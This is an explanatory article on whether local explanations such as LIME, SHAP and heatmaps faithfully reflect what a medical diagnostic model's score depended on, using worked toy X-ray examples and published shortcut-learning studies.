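# Faithful explanations of individual predictions in medical diagnosis

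## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to one prediction?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes in data about a patient and returns a score, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Developers build one by fitting it to the records of past patients with known diagnoses. Many systems also explain why the patient received that score. The explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model's score depended on, even if the diagnosis is wrong or the stated reason seems absurd to a doctor.

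### What the model computes and how people explain it

Models take different kinds of input. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) surveys systems that use scans, electrocardiograms, glucose monitors and wearable sensors. Other models use a table of values from the patient's record, such as age and blood pressure. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function *f* that turns a patient's values *x* into a number *f(x)*, the model score. A threshold then converts the score into a yes or a no.

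Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them, such as a scoring sheet that adds one point for confusion and one for age over 65. Deep neural networks, the usual choice for medical images, are harder to understand. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the networks' millions of parameters, many layers of processing and non-linear path from image to output. A developer can print out every parameter and still not know which part of a scan raised the score.

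Explanations come in several forms. Suppose a model gives a patient a pneumonia score of 0.87. An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to that score, such as a large positive number for low blood oxygen. A heatmap does the same for regions of an image and shows the numbers as colours. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the score would have fallen below the threshold if the patient's oxygen saturation had been 95% instead of 89%. An explanation can also be written reasons, such as "consolidation in the right lower lobe", or a rule, such as "if temperature is above 38.5 °C and the white cell count is raised, the risk is high".

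All of these are local explanations, because they concern one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between methods for individual samples and methods for the aggregate. It also distinguishes post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained, from models that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees, whose own computation serves as the explanation.

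### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of an explanation that can be plausible without being faithful comes from a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces a sentence to accompany another model's decision. In radiology, such a generator would learn to write what radiologists write, but nothing in its training would tie the sentence to the computation that produced the diagnostic model's score.

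Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. The judge would have been more wary of an unconvincing explanation.

Specialists who rate the quality of explanations are measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they do not know how the model reached its prediction. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same objection to tests that compare explanations with expert annotations, and to tests of whether explanations help users make better decisions. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this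 system, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models described as interpretable by design to the same standard, and argue that this description must also be verified.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and every method will have some inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model's computation. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs, which can be as small as a single input. Faithfulness on a single input matters most for diagnosis, because a method may fail for a particular patient despite a good general record, or be accurate for her despite a known flaw.

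Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that nobody can judge an explanation until it is clear what it claims about the model, and that the usual forms of explanation leave this unclear. Suppose a model gives a high score when a scan shows either a shadow on the left lung or fluid around the right one, and a patient has both. An explanation that names only the shadow is correct if it means that the shadow was enough to produce the high score, but wrong if it means that the score depended on the shadow, since the score would stay high without it. Numerical measures of faithfulness each assume one claim or another, and Shanklin and colleagues show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Once the claim is fixed, whether it is true depends on how the model behaves, not on the evaluator's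 taste.

### Is the diagnosis right, does the reason look right, and did the model use it?

People often confuse three questions about an explained prediction, each of which needs different evidence. A culture or a later scan can settle whether the diagnosis is correct. A clinician can judge from knowledge of the disease alone whether the reason given for the diagnosis looks right. Establishing whether the model used that reason requires examining the model itself.

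The hypothetical cases below all involve a chest X-ray model that shows a heatmap with its score. In the hospitals that supplied its training data, staff used a portable machine for the sickest patients, and that machine prints a small marker in the corner of the film. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a watermark on an X-ray to illustrate the kind of dependence that users hope an explanation will reveal.)

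- *A correct diagnosis with a false reason.* A woman has pneumonia in the right lower lobe. The model gives her 0.90 and the heatmap covers that lobe, but the score came from the marker. Her treatment is correct and nobody notices anything. The next patient on the same machine has clear lungs and scores just as high.

- *A faithful explanation that exposes a bad reason.* The woman and her score are the same, and this time the heatmap falls on the marker. It looks ridiculous, and it is the more useful of the two pictures, because the radiologist now knows that the 0.90 adds nothing to her own reading of the film.

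- *A correct diagnosis with a good reason that the explanation hides.* For another patient the model did respond to the infected lobe, but a poor explanation method highlights his shoulder. The doctor sees nonsense and discards a correct score.

- *A wrong diagnosis with a convincing false reason.* A man without pneumonia scores high because of the marker. The heatmap settles on a blood vessel that could pass for an early infection, and the doctor, who had doubts, gives them up.

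- *A wrong diagnosis with a faithful and sensible reason.* A patient has fluid in the lungs from heart failure. The model responded to the shadow it casts, and the heatmap shows as much. The explanation is in order and the diagnosis is still wrong, since the same shadow can have more than one cause.

Jin and colleagues write that untruthful explanations cause two main harms in clinical use. They can lead clinicians to discard a correct score, or persuade them to accept a wrong one. Jin and colleagues add that the second harm becomes more likely when developers choose an explanation method for its plausibility alone.

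How much a clinician can check also depends on the data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel has no meaning, so when a heatmap covers a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney itself or to some other pattern in the same place. Body mass index and glucose each have a meaning, so a doctor who sees them singled out can at least consider whether they are sensible grounds for the score. The doctor is still judging plausibility, but knows what the proposed reason is.

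### Two readings of "local"

"Why did this patient get this score?" can mean two things. It can be a question about sensitivity, meaning which small changes to this patient's inputs would change the score. It can also be a question about comparison, meaning why the score differs from that of a reference population, and then the answer depends on the baseline, the input or population used as the reference. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call sensitivity methods "local" and comparison methods "global", which is confusing because both explain a single input.

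For example, suppose a linear model calculates a pneumonia score in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. The score rises by 0.02 for each year of age and by 0.15 for each unit of white cell count, and falls by 0.10 for each percentage point of oxygen saturation. The patient is 80, with a normal white count and low oxygen.

| Feature | Patient | Population average | Change in score for one unit more | Contribution to the gap from the average |
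|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 80 | 50 | +0.02 | +0.60 |
| White cell count (10⁹/L) | 8 | 8 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 90 | 96 | −0.10 | +0.60 |

The fourth column contains the answers to the sensitivity question, and the last column contains the answers to the comparison question. The entries in the last column add up to 1.20, the difference between this patient's score and the average score. Both columns are faithful to the model, but a reader who confuses them will draw wrong conclusions. For example, white cell count has a contribution of zero, yet the score would change if the count did. More oxygen would lower the score, even though oxygen's contribution is positive.

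In a linear model, multiplication converts one column into the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no such conversion exists in general for neural networks of ordinary complexity. Two networks can have the same attribution for a patient but respond quite differently when a feature changes. The theorem covers methods whose attributions, like the last column, sum to the gap from a baseline, including the widely used SHAP. Methods that take the gradient, the slope of the score at the patient's own values, show how sensitive the score is to each feature but not how much each feature contributed to it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a simulated regression in which gradients gave three linear features almost the same relevance in every case, whatever the features' values.

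Counterfactuals also describe how sensitive a prediction is to its input, but they can involve larger changes than a gradient covers. A counterfactual identifies the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats finding this change as the search for a "but-for" cause, and as a different objective from that of SHAP or LIME, another common attribution method.

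Answers based on comparison also depend on the baseline. If we compare the patient in the table with other 80-year-olds, the contribution of age drops to zero, even though neither the patient nor the model has changed. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) warn that a whole-population baseline can mislead when the user wants to know how the model behaves around one case. They propose a baseline of similar cases instead.

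Researchers and lay users commonly confuse these readings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have misread a feature's attribution as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival in the trial. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a credit decision. Four took a feature's contribution as a guide to what changing it would do. Seven made the reverse mistake and assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. Showing them all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct them. Nine lay people are weak evidence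 about physicians, but someone with medical knowledge could make the same mistake. Günther and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who sees that a heart-disease model's attributions for age are higher for older patients and concludes that her own patient would score higher if he were older. They construct a case in which his score would fall, because a change in age also alters the contributions of his other features.

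Under either reading, an explanation describes only the model's arithmetic. It can show that a higher oxygen value would lower the score, but not whether giving the patient oxygen would help.

### Why one patient's explanation carries weight

A developer who studies a model over thousands of cases can tolerate some wrong explanations, since the errors may cancel out. A clinician acts on one patient, and the explanation may change the decision. Jin and colleagues, who based their guidelines partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons using a prototype for grading brain tumours, report that clinicians judge whether an explanation is reasonable in order to decide whether to accept the model's suggestion. In doing so, clinicians assume that the explanation shows how the model actually reached that suggestion. If it doesn't, an unreasonable explanation is not a reason to doubt the suggestion.

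If an explanation is faithful, a doctor can reasonably use it to decide whether to rely on a prediction. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a doctor who finds a patient's laboratory results worrying and sees from the explanation that the model treated them as no problem. She has good reason to set that prediction aside, even if she trusts the model for most of her other patients. But if the explanation is unfaithful, the model may have given those results their full weight, and she may have rejected its score for a mistake it did not make.

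## Why is a description of the whole model not enough for one patient?

A global explanation can be accurate and still give the wrong reason for a particular patient's score. A small invented model shows this clearly because every answer can be worked out by hand.

### A chest X-ray model with two inputs

Suppose a classifier responds to only two things in a chest X-ray. One is an opacity, a pale area in the lung that may be a sign of infection, which appears in 40% of films. The other is the marker that a portable machine prints in the corner, which appears in 5%. The two occur independently of each other, and the classifier gives these pneumonia scores:

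| What the film shows | Share of patients | Model score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57% | 0.10 | |
| Opacity only | 38% | 0.70 | Patient A |
| Marker only | 3% | 0.90 | Patient B |
| Both | 2% | 0.90 | Patient C |

A common global explanation is permutation importance. In the version used here, an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the patients, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the model again and records the average size of the change in score. Some versions record the loss of accuracy instead.

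Shuffling the opacities gives a patient a different value 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The score then changes by 0.60 if the film has no marker and stays the same if it has one. Since 95% of films have no marker, the importance of opacity is 0.48 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 0.27. Shuffling the markers changes a patient's value only 9.5% of the time. The score then changes by 0.80 if there is no opacity and by 0.20 if there is one, which averages 0.56. The importance of the marker is therefore 0.095 × 0.56, or about 0.05.

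By this measure, opacity matters about five times as much as the marker. A developer who reports that the model relies mainly on opacities is right.

The report is also a good explanation for patient A, because her score would fall from 0.70 to 0.10 without the opacity. Patient B has clear lungs, and his score of 0.90 comes entirely from the marker. Explaining his score by what the model mainly relies on would mean describing an opacity that isn't in his film.

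Patient C's score of 0.90 depends on the marker on her film. The film also contains an opacity, but erasing it would leave the score at 0.90, whereas erasing the marker would lower it to 0.70. Her case is the easiest to get wrong, because a radiologist who sees the opacity and knows that the model relies mainly on opacities will assume that the opacity produced the score.

The choice of threshold can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 0.80 to get alerts only for the most urgent cases. The model now flags five patients in every hundred, all because of the marker, the feature with the lower global importance.

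### Why the average and the patient differ

One cause is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An opacity adds 0.60 to the score of a patient without the marker but nothing to the score of a patient with it. Nearly all patients lack the marker, so the average reflects them.

The other cause is that the marker is rare. It can move a score by 0.80, more than an opacity ever can, but it appears in so few films that its average effect is small. Permutation importance combines how strongly the model responds to a feature with how often that feature varies, while a single patient's score depends only on the response.

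A global explanation can therefore change even when the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital moves the classifier to an intensive care unit where 80% of films carry the marker and 40% still show an opacity. The importance of opacity drops to 0.06 and the marker's rises to 0.18. It would now be accurate to say that the model mainly looks at markers, but patients A, B and C would get the same scores as before, for the same reasons.

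A complete description of the model would not have this problem. The table above covers every patient, but only because there are two features. With 30 yes-or-no features the table would need more than a billion rows, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Any description of a model that size has to be a summary, which will leave out some cases.

The gap closes for additive models, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution to the score:

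f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

Here *b* is a constant and each *g* is a curve that converts one feature's value into points. Changing a feature from one value to another shifts the score by the same amount in every patient, whatever the other features are. A chart of the curves is therefore a global explanation, and it also gives a local one when a doctor looks up her patient's values on it. Linear models are the simplest case, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods describe them correctly. But the developer has to publish the curves rather than each feature's average importance, because rarity distorts that average even without interactions. If an opacity added 0.40 to everyone's score and a marker added 0.50, the opacity's average importance would still be about four times the marker's.

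For non-additive models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For patient B, this takes one extra run with the marker covered.

Global explanations are still the right tool for questions about the model as a whole. A printed marker should have zero importance, so even 0.05 should alarm the developer of the toy classifier. In the best-known case, researchers inspecting a pneumonia model found that asthma lowered its predicted risk. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers can use such findings to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics a trial should balance between its groups. These decisions concern all future patients, so the developer often needs an average.

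### Shortcuts in real diagnostic models

Researchers have trained models similar to the toy classifier on real X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

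A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The figure of 0.931 is correct for the two hospitals combined, but it would mislead a doctor at Mount Sinai, who sees only Mount Sinai patients.

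Zech and colleagues tested whether the link between hospital and disease was responsible by building training sets that differed only in that link. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the disease, and used it more when it was more informative. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia.

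A separate network trained to identify which hospital a film came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but didn't need it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were enough to identify the hospital with near certainty. A real shortcut may therefore be spread across the whole image, and covering one corner would not remove it.

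Within Mount Sinai, a network also made no errors in telling portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. They suggest that a pneumonia model could learn to score portable films higher, as the toy classifier does, but they did not demonstrate this.

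These results are about groups of patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also tested individual films. Many early COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive films from one place and negative films from another, so any difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive films, taken largely from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and negative films from the NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals. A second detector, trained on positive and negative films from the same region of Spain, also did badly on outside data, and simpler networks did no better.

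DeGrave and colleagues then took one positive and one negative film and swapped the markers that show which side of the body is which. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive film and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. The marker swap is direct evidence of what the score depended on for those two patients, which the drop in average performance is not. But a single pair of films cannot show how often the marker decides the outcome.

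Newer kinds of model have similar problems. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenFlamingo model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, whether skin lesions were malignant. They ranked thousands of visual concepts by their average effect on the answer, and "tattoo" and "purpura" came near the top. The pictures that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy.

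To check, Janizek and colleagues drew ink dots on artificially generated pictures of skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" for both lighter and darker skin. When the prompt also included example cases, the dots had this effect only on darker skin. The same kind of interaction separates patient C from patient A. The same ink can affect the prediction for one patient but not another, and rewriting the prompt can remove the effect. The ranking method needs access to a model's internals, so the experiment used small, openly available models. Its result does not establish how the large commercial systems behave.

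Evidence about other recent models is less direct. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its internal layers to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The AUC was 0.840 for films with a drain and 0.812 for films without one. They cite an earlier network with a much wider gap, 0.940 against 0.770. They see signs of a shortcut in how the classifiers' confidence changes from layer to layer, but they advise caution about the data. Of five films they looked at from patients without a collapsed lung, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

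*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large pathology models on tissue-slide images from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The review warns that a model's diagnoses may not rely on the hospital even if the hospital can be identified from the model's internal data. The same warning applies to the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. Their evidence that diagnoses rely on the hospital comes from the training sets with different pneumonia rates.

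### Could validation take the place of explanation?

Some critics accept all of this and conclude that hospitals need better testing, not explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in 2019, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in 2021. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the position, medicine aims for interventions that work, even if nobody knows why. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown, because trials have shown that they work. In the critics' view, a diagnostic model that has passed equally rigorous tests should be accepted on the same basis, and insisting on explanations could push hospitals towards simpler and less accurate models.

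Ghassemi and colleagues object that a doctor looking at a single patient's case often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible, and falls back on intuition. They accept that explanations can be useful in aggregate, for example to someone auditing a model.

The shortcut studies partly support the critics. A test at another hospital exposed the problem in the pneumonia networks, and Zech and colleagues say the methods for finding which features drive a prediction are inexact. A hospital that can afford only one safeguard should probably test the model on its own patients.

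Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both thorough testing and explanations. Testing should be the default for every model, and whether a model also needs explanations depends on its purpose. Software that reconstructs images in the background may not need them, but a tool that predicts complications may need them if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons behind the risk. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs, because diagnostic models may be more like X-ray machines. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to recognise.

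The comparison also fails because a model can score the same film twice, once with the marker and once without. Doctors cannot both give and withhold a drug in the same patient at the same moment, so they have to rely on averages from trials. People can therefore investigate what this patient's score depended on, which is often impossible for the question of why a drug worked in a particular patient.

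A more basic reply is that validated accuracy also describes a population. Suppose that in the hospital testing the toy classifier, everyone with an opacity has pneumonia and nobody else does. With a threshold of 0.50, the model is right about 97 patients in every 100. The other three, like B, have a marker and clear lungs, and the model wrongly diagnoses them with pneumonia. Its accuracy is a good reason to buy the model, but it doesn't help B's doctor, who sees a score of 0.90, the highest the model ever gives, and can't tell that her patient is one of the three.

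Comparing scores with outcomes would have revealed the toy classifier's error, which the cruder test missed. Five patients in every hundred score 0.90, all because of the marker, and only two of the five have pneumonia. In a real model, other patients will reach the same score for good reasons, which will make the errors harder to see. The testers then have to examine the patients with the marker separately, so somebody must first suspect the marker. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed colours and printed text in the emergency films only after going through the images by hand.

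Smaller groups also give less reliable figures. One of the test sets that Pedersen and colleagues used has 21,770 films from two makes of scanner, but only four cases of collapsed lung come from one of those makes, too few for a dependable accuracy figure. Testing on narrower groups can bring the population closer to the patient, but the groups usually become too small to give reliable results before they match her closely.

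Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in films from new hospitals, so a model that relied on either could keep some of its accuracy there for the wrong reason. Similarly, hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains may do well wherever it is tested. As Zech and colleagues point out, it might then miss the patient who most needs the diagnosis, one who has just arrived in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images to see what the networks were using. The performance figures gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma, an eye disease.

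These replies justify wanting to know why one patient received her score, but not showing doctors whatever an explanation method produces. A convincing but false reason for patient B's score would leave his doctor worse off than the score alone. Trials with clinicians are needed to find out whether doctors catch more errors when they see explanations. Whether the explanations are faithful is a separate question, and the answer depends on how each method computes its attributions.

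## How do LIME and SHAP explain one patient's score, and when do they misstate it?

LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for explaining one score from a model that reads patient records, and both also work on text and images. Neither needs access to the model's internals. Each runs the model many times on altered versions of the patient's data and condenses the resulting scores into one number per feature. They differ in which alterations they make and how they weight them. These differences are enough to change the explanation for patient C, whose film shows both an opacity and a marker.

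### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. In the paper's example of a flu model, the explanation for one patient lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

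The method has five steps:

1. Describe the patient as a set of parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a scan they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off a random selection of parts, for example by greying out patches. For a table of numbers, the usual version adds random noise to each value instead.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
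4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the patient.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear equation with a few features, to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model *g*, out of a permitted family, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *f* is the diagnostic model, *z* is an altered copy of the patient's data, and *z′* lists the parts still switched on in that copy. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the model's scores, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out equations with more than ten features. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the patient and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, only the closest copies count. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained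 a prediction from 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

Patient C has two parts to switch, so there are only four films to score. The original gets 0.90, the film without the opacity 0.90, the film without the marker 0.70 and the film with neither 0.10. Suppose that each switched feature multiplies a copy's weight by *w*. The original then has weight 1, the two films with one change have weight *w*, and the film with two changes has weight *w*². The fitted coefficients are

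opacity: 0.6w / (1 + w)  marker: (0.2 + 0.8w) / (1 + w)

The opacity adds 0.60 to the score when the marker is absent and nothing when it is present. The opacity's coefficient is a weighted average of those two effects, and *w* sets how much the films without a marker count. The coefficient is 0.30 if all four films count equally (*w* = 1) and 0.055 if *w* = 0.1. As *w* approaches zero, the opacity's coefficient approaches 0 and the marker's approaches 0.20, which are the drops in score from removing each feature alone.

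The opacity's coefficient therefore changes more than fivefold with the size of the neighbourhood, and nothing about the patient or the model determines which size is right. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) gives the default width for tabular data as three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. If each switch counts as a distance of one, this width makes *w* about 0.41 for patient C and the opacity's coefficient 0.17.

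The simple model can also fit badly. With *w* = 1, its equation gives patient C a score of 1.05, which is impossible for a probability, and it is off by 0.15 on all four films. With *w* = 0.1, it gives her 0.905, close to the true 0.90, but it gives the film with neither feature 0.60 instead of 0.10. That error is reasonable for a method that aims to be accurate only near the patient's film. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which would at least warn a doctor about the 1.05.

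They also point out that an explanation made of patches cannot show some kinds of model behaviour. For example, if a model calls any sepia-toned photograph "retro", highlighting particular patches cannot explain why, because the tint covers the whole photograph. The emergency films at Mount Sinai, which had black and white reversed, could cause the same problem. If a pneumonia model had learned to respond to the reversal, LIME would still highlight some patches of lung.

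### SHAP divides the gap from the average

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to models as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the patient's score and the average score in a baseline population.

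To calculate the shares, start with no information about the patient. The best guess at the score is then the population average. Reveal the patient's features one at a time, and record how much the expected score moves each time. The movement depends on what has come before, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with *p* features, feature *i* gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

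The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value *v(S)* is the expected score when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the baseline population. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The toy classifier's average score is 0.368. If we know only that a film shows an opacity, the expected score is 0.71 (95% of such films score 0.70 and 5% score 0.90). If we know only that it has a marker, the expected score is 0.90. Patient C has two possible orders:

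| Order | Expected score | Opacity's share | Marker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity first | 0.368 → 0.71 → 0.90 | +0.342 | +0.190 |
| Marker first | 0.368 → 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | +0.532 |
| Average | | +0.171 | +0.361 |

The two averages add up to 0.532, the gap between her score and the population's. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. They prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties.

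LIME's explanation is also such a sum, so the theorem applies to it. Its usual weights violate local accuracy or consistency, and the score of 1.05 is a failure of local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called this method Kernel SHAP. The weights are infinite for the complete patient and for the patient with every feature missing, which forces the equation to match the model exactly in both cases. If the baseline is a single film with neither feature, SHAP gives C's opacity 0.30 and her marker 0.50. LIME with *w* = 1 gives the same two numbers, but SHAP adds them to a starting score of 0.10 to get the correct score of 0.90.

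Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly for one particular choice of *v*. For other models, the software usually has to sample the subsets.

### What the opacity's +0.171 means

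SHAP attributes about a third of the gap between C's score and the average (+0.171) to the opacity, yet removing the opacity from her film would leave the score at 0.90. Both statements are true of the model, because the +0.171 comes entirely from the order in which we learn about the opacity before the marker. It describes how C differs from the population, but her doctor can't use it to tell what would change her score.

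The answers for the same film under different settings are easiest to see side by side:

| Method | Opacity | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from C's film | 0 | 0.20 |
| LIME, *w* = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.255 |
| LIME, *w* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| SHAP, general population | 0.171 | 0.361 |
| SHAP, intensive care population | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The intensive care row uses the unit where 80% of films carry the marker. The average score there is 0.788, so the gap between her score and the average is smaller. If the baseline contains only patients with markers, the average is 0.90 and both attributions are zero, even though the marker still keeps her score above 0.70.

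In this example, every method ranks the marker above the opacity. But a doctor who wants to know whether the opacity mattered gets answers ranging from "not at all" to "a good deal", depending on the method.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The mismatch between attributions and what would change a score extends well beyond toy models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method common for images, both have these properties.

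The theorem also makes assumptions about the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and the baseline must include people outside that range. For any behaviour a user has in mind near the patient, the family of possible models must include models that behave that way there and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. The toy classifier doesn't, because its inputs are two on-off switches, so patient C illustrates the result but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

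A one-input example shows how the proof works. Suppose two models score patients on oxygen saturation alone. Both give 0.60 to a patient at 90% and 0.20 to everyone in the baseline, who are all at 95% or above. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.40 in both models. But as saturation rises from 90%, the score falls steadily in one model, while in the other it climbs until 92% and then drops. A doctor therefore can't tell from the attribution which way the score would move at 91%. The general proof uses the same idea, keeping the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changing it far away to give the attribution any chosen value.

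Bilodeau and colleagues describe the consequence as doing no better than random guessing, in a precise sense. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether raising a feature raises or lowers the score. Like a diagnostic test, the user's rule has a sensitivity and a specificity, here calculated for the least favourable model in the family. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, and always answering "raises" gives 100% for one and 0% for the other, so the sum is 100% in both cases. By the theorem, no rule for reading the attribution can achieve a higher sum. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero for a marker would not prove that the model ignores that marker.

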